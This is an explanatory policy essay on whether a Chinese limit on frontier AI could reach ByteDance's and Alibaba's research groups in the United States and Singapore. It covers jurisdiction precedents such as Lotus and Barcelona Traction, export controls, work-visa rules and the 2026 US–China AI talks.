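# Chinese AI Firms' Research Groups Abroad and Whether Chinese Restraint Would Bind Them

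## What a Chinese restraint on frontier AI would be, and which states could enforce it abroad

Several of China's largest technology companies do part of their AI research outside mainland China. ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, has AI researchers in the United States and Singapore. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, also has a group in Singapore, and Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and chips, runs research centres in Europe. Most people in these groups have a contract with a local subsidiary, a company that the Chinese firm owns or controls but that exists under local law. This arrangement is fairly simple for tax and employment purposes, because the subsidiary follows local law.

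Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building them. Suppose China promised that Chinese firms would train no model above some level of capability. It would be unclear whether the promise covered a ByteDance researcher in San Jose, California, who works for an American company on American soil and may not be a Chinese citizen, but whose budget and research agenda come from Beijing. If the promise excluded the researcher, ByteDance could move its most advanced work to California without China breaking its word. If it included the researcher, China would have made a commitment about conduct in a place where its police have no authority.

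As of December 2026, China has accepted no limit on how capable a model its firms may build, and neither has the United States. How a restraint would work therefore has to be inferred from general international law and from the little the two governments have agreed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published China's version in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House version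 has the same content but calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what notice each side would owe the other.

President Trump had ruled out more than this on the day of the summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China's position was the same. His description of China's position seems at odds with the headline of The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026), in which Xi urges safeguards while Trump resists curbs. The two accounts may be compatible, because a government can want AI under human control without wanting a ceiling on what its firms build.

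Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, told a New York audience before the November round that the dialogue would let the two countries share methods of testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would widen a pledge about nuclear weapons that Xi and President Biden made in 2024. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for closer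 coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement.

Neither account includes a limit on training, computing power or capability. Even in Bessent's version, the military pledge concerns the use of AI, so a laboratory in San Jose or Shenzhen could comply with it fully and still build whatever it liked. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls still open.

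### One-sided, mutual and treaty-based restraint

A future restraint could differ from the present talks in many ways, but for a research group abroad, who else accepts it would matter most.

If China restrained frontier AI alone, the host state, meaning the country where the research group works, would have no limit of its own to enforce. Training a very large model in San Jose, for example, breaks no American law. American courts would not enforce the Chinese limit either. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and the principle still holds. Legislators can make exceptions. The Lacey Act, an American statute, makes it an offence to trade in wildlife taken in breach of a foreign country's law, and Congress could in theory write something similar for AI. It would then be holding people in California to a limit that the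 United States had declined for itself. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump's stated reason for avoiding new guardrails was to preserve American leadership. A government with that aim has every reason to let the researchers continue, preferably for an American employer.

US export controls affect Chinese firms' research groups, but their purpose is to keep advanced chips and know-how from reaching China. In November the Commerce Department extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, as AsiaOne also reports. They can hinder a ByteDance laboratory, but they do not limit what an engineer in California may build.

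Under a mutual restraint, where the United States accepts the same limits as China, American law would apply those limits to everyone in California, including ByteDance's staff in San Jose, whoever owned the laboratory. Singapore and the European states would have promised nothing, so a Chinese firm's group in Singapore would face no such limits from its host state, just as the San Jose group would face none under a one-sided Chinese restraint. The same would be true of an American firm's group in London, so Beijing would have the same worry about American firms abroad that Washington has about Chinese ones.

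If a mutual restraint set a national limit on, say, the total computing power used for training, foreign-owned laboratories could also be counted twice or not at all. The San Jose group would be counted twice if the United States counted everything on its soil and China counted everything its firms did anywhere. It would not be counted at all if the United States counted only American-owned laboratories and China counted only those on Chinese soil.

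A wider treaty would include the host states. China has said it prefers to work at this level. Asked whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A treaty would still reach only the states that joined it, and each member would normally have to pass its own law before its police could act. A firm could also move a group to a country outside the treaty, which is one reason several arms-control treaties require members to bind their own citizens abroad too.

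None of the three looks close. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw an opening only for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The outcome of the Shenzhen meeting matched that assessment.

### Territory, nationality and control

Any restraint has to become a rule that binds particular people and companies, and a state needs a recognised link to the conduct it regulates. Three such links matter for research groups abroad.

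The most familiar basis for jurisdiction is territory. A territorial rule applies to whatever is done on a state's soil, whoever does it. If China wrote its restraint as a ban on training certain models in China, the ban would not apply to the San Jose group.

A nationality rule instead follows a state's citizens and companies wherever they go. China already has such a rule in its Criminal Law, which applies to Chinese citizens who commit offences abroad, although the authorities may choose not to prosecute if the maximum penalty is three years or less. A similar rule for AI would bind a Chinese citizen working in San Jose but not an American colleague.

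For companies, the difficulty is determining their nationality. The leading authority is the 1970 judgment in *Barcelona Traction* by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Barcelona Traction was a holding company for electricity businesses in Spain. Its founders incorporated it in Toronto in 1911, but by the time a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgians owned most of its shares, according to Belgium. Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The International Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one because the injured party was the company, which was Canadian. It held that a company has the nationality of the state under whose law it was incorporated and where it has its registered office, regardless of its owners' nationality.

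On that test a subsidiary incorporated in California is an American company, even if Beijing directs everything it does. A strict nationality rule would also miss the ultimate parents of ByteDance and Alibaba, which are Cayman Islands companies, so China would have to target the operating companies in Beijing and Hangzhou. The rule would cover Huawei's parent, which is a Shenzhen company.

*Barcelona Traction* is a limited guide here because it decided which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, not which state may regulate the company. The court also accepted that judges may sometimes look behind the corporate form. States that want to regulate foreign subsidiaries have read this as leaving them room to do so, and they use control rules, which bind activity that a state or its firms direct, wherever it happens. The American embargo on Cuba, for instance, applies to foreign companies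 that Americans own or control. A Chinese restraint meant to cover San Jose would almost certainly need a control rule.

Host states tend to resist such rules, and the best-known clash closely resembles the San Jose case, with the United States in China's place. In 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with a Texan parent, had contracted to deliver geophones (ground sensors for seismic surveys) to a French buyer, and it withheld them because of the ban. The buyer sued in The Hague. The judge treated Sensor as a Dutch company, found that none of the accepted grounds of jurisdiction supported the American rule, and ordered delivery. The administration lifted the ban that November. The judgment came from a district court and binds nobody outside the Netherlands,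 but it shows that a subsidiary's local courts, which are nearer than its parent's government, can order it to do what that government forbids.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law gives a state a good deal of freedom to make rules about conduct abroad but almost none to enforce them there. The usual authority for this distinction is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its French officer of the watch and convicted him of manslaughter. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something he did on a French ship outside Turkish waters.

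The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority held that a state may apply its law, in its own courts, to acts committed abroad, unless a rule of international law forbids it. Lawyers have disputed the breadth of that statement ever since, and later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea. The court also held, in a part of the judgment that has lasted better, that without permission a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

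China could thus pass a law covering the San Jose laboratory, but it could not send an inspector to look at the servers or an officer to detain a researcher without US consent. American prosecutors have acted against unauthorized Chinese policing. In December 2024 Chen Jinping pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to act as an illegal agent of the Chinese government, having helped to open an undeclared Chinese police station in Manhattan.

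But a state can get around the limit, as Turkey did in *Lotus* by waiting until the lieutenant came ashore to enforce its law. China can act on everyone and everything within its own borders, and its 2026 rules on investment abroad, technology exports and travel draw on that power. Most importantly, it can act on the parent company. If Beijing orders ByteDance's management to close a project in San Jose, the management can cut the budget and replace the subsidiary's directors, as any parent company may. This doesn't violate American law, and no Chinese official has to leave China.

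This is probably the strongest instrument China has, but it stops working when people leave the firm. California law voids most agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor, so a researcher in California whose project is closed can move to an American laboratory within days.

### What a group abroad may hold

How much leaks out in that way depends on what the group has. Its people are the most mobile part, and they take with them their knowledge of which training recipes work and which expensive experiments failed. No government can recall that knowledge. The group may also hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and they fit in a file, so a group with a copy of a model trained in China would keep it even if all training stopped. Access to computing power is easier to police because it depends on data centres,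 which are large, use a lot of electricity and have owners whom the host state can question.

The two governments would also have different information about the same group. Chinese officials could read the parent's budgets and instructions but would have to rely on its account of what was running on servers in California. American officials could inspect the servers, payroll and visas, but might still be unable to tell who had ordered a training run or whether the resulting model exceeded a limit set by Beijing. The questions for each group are therefore whether China can reach it, whether the host state would police it, and what each government would need to know to do so.

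## ByteDance's AI research groups in the United States

ByteDance does its frontier AI work in a unit called Seed, founded in 2023. Seed has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States and about 1,000 staff, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a December 2026 profile on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. Seed's language models power Doubao, China's most downloaded chatbot for most of 2025, and Seed also makes the video generator Seedance.

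In February 2026 ByteDance's Seed unit was advertising nearly 100 jobs in San Jose, Los Angeles and Seattle, according to *ByteDance building out artificial intelligence team in US*, a Bloomberg story in The Star that drew on ByteDance's careers page. The company did not answer questions about the postings. The postings don't show how large the American groups are, and ByteDance may have filled only some of the jobs. Still, nearly 100 openings is a lot for a unit of 1,000, and ByteDance was advertising them only weeks after selling most of TikTok's American business under a law that Congress had written with the company in mind.

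*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined postings from six Chinese developers, including Seed, and found that 93% of those with a stated location were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. The figure combines all six companies and does not show Seed's share.

### The work in San Jose and Seattle

In January 2026 Seed was hiring a researcher in San Jose to work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. ByteDance's job posting *Research Scientist, LLM Pretraining (Seed-LLM)* (2026) lists a salary of $208,800 to $616,000 a year plus equity, and the duties include improving very large models and leading work on training data. ByteDance's *Research Scientist* (2025) advertises another San Jose job, in model evaluation. The researcher would design tests based on how a model works internally and try to predict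 the limits of its performance.

The American offices seem to do much of the work on training systems, the software that lets thousands of chips work on one model without stalling. All six jobs featured on the responsible team's web page, ByteDance Seed's *Infrastructures*, are in Seattle or San Jose. So are all five on the language-model team's page, ByteDance Seed's *LLM*. But both pages are in English and may just show the jobs that English readers are most likely to want. One San Jose job for a new PhD, ByteDance's *Research Engineer Graduate (AI Training Systems & RL Infrastructure)*, involves spreading training runs over large clusters of chips and building systems for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A science group in San Jose also builds models of proteins and other molecules and works closely with a drug discovery team, according to ByteDance's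 *Research Scientist in Foundation Models for Science*.

Together, these jobs cover most of the skills a company needs to build a frontier language model. They don't show whether the American offices have the computing power to train one or hold the weights of the models they work on.

Author lists are of limited help because Seed publishes its main technical reports under collective names. Its report on Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles both images and text, lists only the "Seed Multimodal Team" as author. Smaller papers name individuals, and some show collaboration across the Pacific. The first paper about DPLM, a family of protein models, appeared in 2024. Its first author was a student at Nanjing University, and its last author, usually the senior researcher, was Gu Quanquan, who had joined the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2018 and Seed in 2023.

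Gu is also the best individual test of whether Americans lead the research or support it. *顾全全离开字节Seed，豆包收费是一条暗线*, an article on his departure in June 2026 from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reports that he moved into language-model pretraining in early 2025 and built a team for optimisation and scaling, which worked on Seed 2.0, the company's flagship model. The article relies partly on Gu's own posts. A few days later, a person at Seed told reporters that Gu had taken part in some of the pretraining and biology work but had headed neither, according to 钛媒体's *字节Seed相关人士回应顾全全离职传闻*. Gu had reason to describe his role generously, and Seed had reason to play it down. Even in Seed's version, a researcher recruited from an American university worked on pretraining, which is the work a restraint would most need to cover.

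The American groups appear to do more than support work, since they contribute to the same models as their colleagues in China. But they are probably not a second headquarters, because no public evidence shows them leading the development of a flagship model from start to finish.

### Who directs the work

Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, has led Seed's basic research since early 2025. He reports directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. 雷峰网 reports that Wu divided the research into three tiers, for long-range exploration, the next generation of models and the current generation, and pushed teams to share their data and code internally. By late 2025, Zhu Wenjia, who had run Seed before Wu, was also reporting to him.

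In August 2026 Seed reorganised again and created four departments, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). Pretrain Data brings together people who had prepared training data separately for text, code, images and speech. Horizon RL gathers some of the reinforcement learning researchers. The other two refine finished models, one for office work and agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and one for chat. The reported 5 trillion-parameter model was at an early stage of discussion.

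ByteDance organizes these departments by function rather than location, which would complicate any limit on AI research. A researcher in San Jose might write the filter that cleans the training data for a model ByteDance trains in China. If a restraint counted training runs by the location of the computers, China would have to account for the model and nobody would have to account for the work in San Jose. If it counted work on models above the limit wherever people did it, inspectors would have to trace individual contributions through a shared code base. Because the work is shared across offices, there may also be no separate San Jose project to close.

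In October ByteDance set up its newest department, a safety team called Alignment & Preparedness under Yan Lin, who reports to Wu, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The team will write rules for how models should behave, keep agents within the limits their users set, and address the risk that models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Seed is recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose and has promised them computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

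Under a Chinese restraint, this team would probably measure whether new models exceeded the limit. Some of its members would be in California, where American officials could interview them. Seed has also said it will seek independent testing, which might let outsiders see results that neither government could otherwise get. So far these are recruitment promises, and the team is two months old. A firm's own testers would also be under pressure to pass its models.

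### What American law covers today

American law applies in full to the San Jose staff, but not much of it concerns AI research.

The main instrument is export control. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send certain listed technologies to China, including by email. Showing a listed technology to a Chinese citizen in San Jose also counts as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt.

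The US export control list covers know-how for making advanced chips, but generally not the ordinary knowledge involved in building a language model, such as training code, data recipes and the results of failed experiments. A Chinese citizen can therefore work on pretraining in San Jose without a licence, and ByteDance can send most of the results to China. When the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips in 2022 and 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements. The controls probably affect the infrastructure team most, because its research topics include designing models together with next-generation hardware. An engineer who received a chip designer's unpublished specifications might need a licence before sharing them with a Chinese colleague.

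In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Under the rule, Seed could still have trained such a model in California, but it would have needed a licence to send the weights to Beijing.

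Some rules depend on who the customer is. Nobody in the United States may support Chinese military intelligence or foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction, even with technology that would otherwise need no licence. In August lawmakers from both parties asked the Trump administration for a similar ban covering Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence and security agencies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). That ban would affect a Seed researcher only if their work was for such an agency.

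Rules on data may matter more to the science group than rules on technology. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has barred American companies from giving Chinese-controlled companies bulk access to certain human biological data, with a threshold of only 100 people for genomes. This would be a problem for a drug discovery project that used American patients' genomes if colleagues in China could open the files, but not for a protein model trained on public databases.

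Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can also block transactions involving information technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, and it could plausibly block sales of a Seed model in the United States too. Because the order also covers the use of such technology, a determined administration might try to extend it to what ByteDance runs in its own offices, but that would be a new application and ByteDance would surely sue. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews purchases of American businesses. It reviewed ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, the app that became part of TikTok, but it has no general power over an office that a foreign company opens and staffs itself.

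Trade-secret law protects the employers Seed recruits from. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking documents about Google's AI chips and data centres while planning a company in China. A Google researcher who brought such files to Seed would also risk conviction. But ByteDance owns what its staff discover in San Jose, so sending those discoveries to Beijing is not theft.

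The strictest American measure against ByteDance is the 2024 law that forced the TikTok sale. It bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing an app that a foreign adversary controls, and it names ByteDance and TikTok. Other companies count as controlled if foreign ownership reaches 20%, wherever they are incorporated, so ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new American TikTok company. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because the government had good reason to worry about the data TikTok collected on Americans.

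The law would apply to a ByteDance chatbot in an American app store, but not to an office that doesn't serve the public. It still shows how easily Congress can avoid the problem of corporate nationality that defeated Belgium in *Barcelona Traction*. Congress wrote a rule based on who controls a company, applied it on American soil and named ByteDance. It could write a similar rule for laboratories.

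### Whether any of this limits research

People often describe American technology rules as controlling the flow of technology to China but not research itself. Suppose Seed's American staff trained a model in California that was more capable than anything China had promised to allow, and kept it there. They would break none of the federal rules described above, as long as they had a legitimate right to the data and knowledge they used. Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, and the staff would have exported and sold nothing.

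The TikTok law and the supplier reviews cover products and services coming into the United States from China. Treasury Department rules that took effect in January 2025 use training computation to single out Chinese developers, but they restrict American investors, who may not make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The rules do not prohibit ByteDance from training such models.

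California comes closest to regulating the research. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of who owns the developer. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. It is not publicly known whether Seed has trained a model that large. If it has, the act would also protect a safety researcher in San Jose who warned the authorities of a catastrophic danger. But the act does not limit how capable models can be, and the Trump administration has been hostile to state AI laws.

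The American rules could even make a Chinese restraint harder to enforce. If the US government cut the laboratory off from Beijing, as it tried to do with TikTok's user data, China could no longer easily influence the laboratory through ByteDance. The laboratory's managers would have good legal reasons not to tell ByteDance's headquarters what they were training, so Chinese officials would lose their main source of information.

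### Which measures of 2026 would cover a Chinese-owned laboratory

In September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. ByteDance has a new safety team but has made no such promise to Washington. The government could invite it to sign, but President Trump seems unlikely to do so while the chairman of a House committee accuses the company of working "hand-in-hand with the Chinese Communist Party".

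Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed stronger rules in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training runs. If Congress wrote this as an ordinary territorial rule, it would apply to Seed in San Jose as well as Anthropic in San Francisco, but it would work less well on a laboratory that is part of a larger foreign one. For example, Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successor. Seed could observe that delay in San Jose while its colleagues in Beijing used the same model immediately, unless China had agreed to an equivalent rule.

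The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and some of their precursors and pause advanced AI development. Such a general ban would presumably bind everyone in the country, including ByteDance's engineers, but it would need careful wording to cover a researcher in San Jose who contributed code to a forbidden model on servers in China. Neither the bill nor Amodei's proposals have become law, and the only one of the three measures in force does not cover ByteDance.

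If the United States agreed to a mutual restraint covering all AI built on its soil, it could not keep that promise through an agreement with American firms alone. It would need a statute or binding order that also covered foreign-owned laboratories, and the drafters would have to decide whether writing code in California for a model in China counted as building that model.

### What Congress has asked for

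Officials in Washington have focused much more on Chinese products and Chinese access to American technology than on Chinese laboratories in California. On 18 November, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, objected to reported talks about Microsoft selling ByteDance AI cloud services and access to OpenAI's models, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026). He asked Microsoft for a briefing and did not mention ByteDance's own researchers in the United States.

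Two days later Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation centres on American companies that use these models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The chairmen compared the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. They also complained that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Their main recommendations, which do not include closing Chinese research offices, are to build American alternatives, find out which Chinese models are in use, share information about threats and penalise the copying of American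 models' abilities.

Seed's hiring does fit that complaint about data, since some of its American job postings in February were for people to produce "international data" for ByteDance's language models. The committees' finding could easily lead to an inquiry into who was doing this work in Los Angeles or Seattle, though no such inquiry is publicly known.

A bill that Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025 would have gone further by barring Americans from AI research in cooperation with Chinese companies. On a natural reading, it would have covered an American working for Seed in San Jose, but it has not become law. As of December 2026, no federal agency appears to have taken public action specifically against ByteDance's American research offices.

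### What Washington would want from the group

If China promised to restrain its AI research, American officials might be glad to help it keep the promise, because that would help the United States keep its lead in AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties at a Senate hearing in June wanted to keep that lead. But if only China were restrained, American officials would have nothing to enforce, and any researchers who lost their jobs on Beijing's orders could look for work at Google and Meta, both within driving distance.

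Researchers already move in both directions between ByteDance and American companies. Qiao Siyuan left Google for Seed in early 2025 and had moved to Meta by November, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang Lu went from Google to ByteDance in 2024 and then to Apple. Nothing suggests that the government was involved in these ordinary career moves, but they show that American companies want these researchers. Senator Pete Ricketts told a hearing in December 2025 that whoever had the best talent, chips and algorithms would win the AI race, and someone who thinks that way would rather hire Seed's researchers than stop them from working.

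Washington could also expel the company. Moolenaar's description of ByteDance is hard to reconcile with tolerating its laboratories, and the TikTok law shows that Congress can force ByteDance out of a business it has spent years building. But the staff would not have to leave with the company. Citizens and permanent residents could stay and work for anyone. Foreign staff on H-1B visas, the usual visas for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or change their status before they must leave. If the government made that easy, Seed's staff would move to American firms. If it made it hard for Chinese citizens, some of the most experienced people would return to China, where a restraint would at least bind them. The listing for Seed's evaluation job in San Jose ruled out H-1B sponsorship, so some of the staff probably already had the right to work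 in the United States.

If only China restrained its companies, Washington would most likely keep the talent, since it could do so by leaving the labour market alone. Taking a hard line against ByteDance would have much the same result if visa rules stayed generous. China would then have slowed its own companies and strengthened their main competitors, and Chinese officials would surely foresee this before promising anything.

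Mutual restraint would give the American government its own reason to police ByteDance's San Jose laboratory, which it might well inspect more closely than an American-owned one. American officials would also see ByteDance's code, methods and perhaps model weights during those inspections, so Beijing might prefer to close the laboratory before they began.

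## ByteDance and Alibaba research groups in Singapore, and rented computing power nearby

If ByteDance closed its American laboratories, Singapore would be an obvious place to continue the work. Seed already has a laboratory there, and TikTok has one of its two headquarters in the city. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, was living there in 2024, when TikTok told an American court that he was a Chinese national who owned about 21% of the parent company. Alibaba also does AI research in Singapore. Both companies are close to a large supply of advanced American chips for rent, much of it across the strait in Malaysia. American export controls bar them from getting such chips in China.

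### ByteDance's Seed laboratory

ByteDance does not publish the size of Seed's Singapore group or say who heads it. Seed's departments span its offices, so staff in Singapore presumably report to managers in other cities, mostly in China.

Published work from Singapore is also hard to identify, because papers usually give an author's company but not the office. The clearest evidence is in computer vision. Depth Anything, a family of models that estimate how far away each object in an ordinary photograph is, began in 2024 as a joint project between TikTok and the University of Hong Kong. Seed released a third generation in November 2025. Two of the senior authors, Feng Jiashi and Kang Bingyi, had earlier been at the National University of Singapore. The university also worked with ByteDance on MagicAnimate, a 2023 system that animates a still picture of a person.

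These models are tiny compared with a frontier language model, and a limit on frontier AI would probably not cover them. But ByteDance has also recruited in Singapore for Seed's language models, so the group may well contribute to Doubao, as the American offices do. No public evidence shows that the group has trained a flagship model from start to finish.

### Alibaba in Singapore and the United States

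When Alibaba founded its research arm, DAMO Academy, in 2017, it announced sites in seven cities, five of them outside China. The Singapore site is best known for SeaLLM, a set of language models for Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai and other Southeast Asian languages, first released in late 2023. The team built the first version by taking Llama 2, a model the American company Meta had released openly, and training it further on regional text. This needs only a small fraction of the computing power required to train a model from scratch. A restraint that counted only the computing power a firm used itself would miss most work of this kind, however capable the starting model was. Bing Lidong, who led the language team, has since left for MiroMind, an AI start-up founded by the Chinese entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao.

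The Qwen team, which makes Alibaba's flagship models, works mainly in China, and there is no public evidence that staff in Singapore pretrain them. Alibaba mostly supplies Qwen to Singapore rather than developing it there. In November 2025 AI Singapore, the national AI programme, released a version of its SEA-LION language model built on Qwen. A Chinese restraint would affect what the programme could build on next, which gives Singapore's government a small reason not to want one.

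Alibaba's joint institute with Nanyang Technological University opened in 2018 with about 50 researchers from the two partners, to apply AI to health care, homes and urban transport. The partners also run a laboratory on sustainable e-commerce, partly funded by A*STAR, a Singaporean state research agency. None of this is close to frontier AI. But because the university employs many of the researchers and the state provides some of the funding, Alibaba's management in Hangzhou could withdraw its money and staff but, unlike with a subsidiary, could not close the work down.

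Alibaba's American offices date from the same 2017 plan, which named San Mateo in California and Bellevue near Seattle. DAMO researchers in New York later worked on PANDA, a system that detects pancreatic cancer in ordinary CT scans. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave PANDA a status that speeds up review. Alibaba closed DAMO's quantum computing laboratory in 2023. It is not publicly known how many AI researchers Alibaba still employs in the United States, or whether any of them work on Qwen. American law would treat these researchers much as it treats Seed's staff.

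### What Singaporean law could do

No Singaporean law appears to limit how capable a model a company may train or how much computing power it may use. The government's main guidance, including a 2024 framework for generative AI, is voluntary. The Copyright Act of 2021 makes training easier by letting companies with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, including commercial analysis, and contracts cannot override this right. If China alone restrained its firms, Seed's Singapore staff could keep training models without breaking any local rule.

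Singapore's main export control law is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since 2003. It requires a permit to send listed goods and technology out of Singapore, including by intangible transfers such as emailing a controlled design to Beijing or putting it on a server in Singapore for someone abroad to open. A first offence can bring two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the technology's value, whichever is greater. The list follows those agreed by groups of exporting states, which concentrate on weapons and on equipment and know-how with military uses. Ordinary training code and model weights are not on them. Unlisted technology needs a permit only if the exporter knows or suspects that it is for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them.

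Even if Singapore added powerful model weights to the list, the act would apply only when they left the country, so Seed could train a model in Singapore and keep it there without a permit. The act also has no real equivalent of the American deemed export, so a Chinese citizen in Singapore can generally learn a listed technology from a colleague without a permit.

The Significant Investments Review Act, in force since March 2024, lets the government vet the investors and senior managers of companies it designates as critical to national security. Anyone acquiring shares in a designated company must report a stake of 5% and obtain approval at 12%, 25% and 50%. The first nine companies designated included oil refiners and units of the defence group ST Engineering, but no AI laboratory. ByteDance set up its own subsidiary in Singapore, so there was no purchase to review. Designating the subsidiary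 would give ministers a say over who ran it, but not directly over what it trained.

Work passes are probably the government's strongest means of controlling these laboratories. Most foreign professionals need an Employment Pass, which ties them to one employer. Since 2023 most applicants have had to pass a points test that favours firms with staff from many countries, which puts a laboratory staffed largely from China at a disadvantage. However, AI specialists can earn bonus points, and anyone paid at least S$22,500 a month is exempt. Pass holders who lose their jobs generally have 30 days to find another employer or leave, half the time the United States allows, so officials could empty much of a laboratory within weeks by cancelling passes. In a related case, Singapore has barred Alice Huang, a former top executive of the computing company Megaspeed, from returning, according to *Singapore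 studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). But these powers don't apply to Singaporean citizens, and a researcher who has to leave Singapore can take a job in California as easily as in Beijing.

### How Singapore treats other states' export controls

Singapore gives more weight to rules that many states have agreed on than to rules that one state has made alone. It turns United Nations sanctions into binding regulations under a 2001 statute, but rarely adopts other sanctions. Its 2022 restrictions on Russia, which had no UN mandate, were an exception.

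In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong applied the principle to American chip controls. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026), he said that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls, but would ensure that businesses operating there complied with them. These two statements are hard to reconcile, but in practice the government has done so by prosecuting people for breaking Singaporean law while evading American law.

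In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men, two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen, with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. Home Affairs Minister K. Shanmugam said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and that the deals were worth about US$390 million. Breaking an American export rule is not in itself an offence in Singapore, but deceiving a supplier is, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

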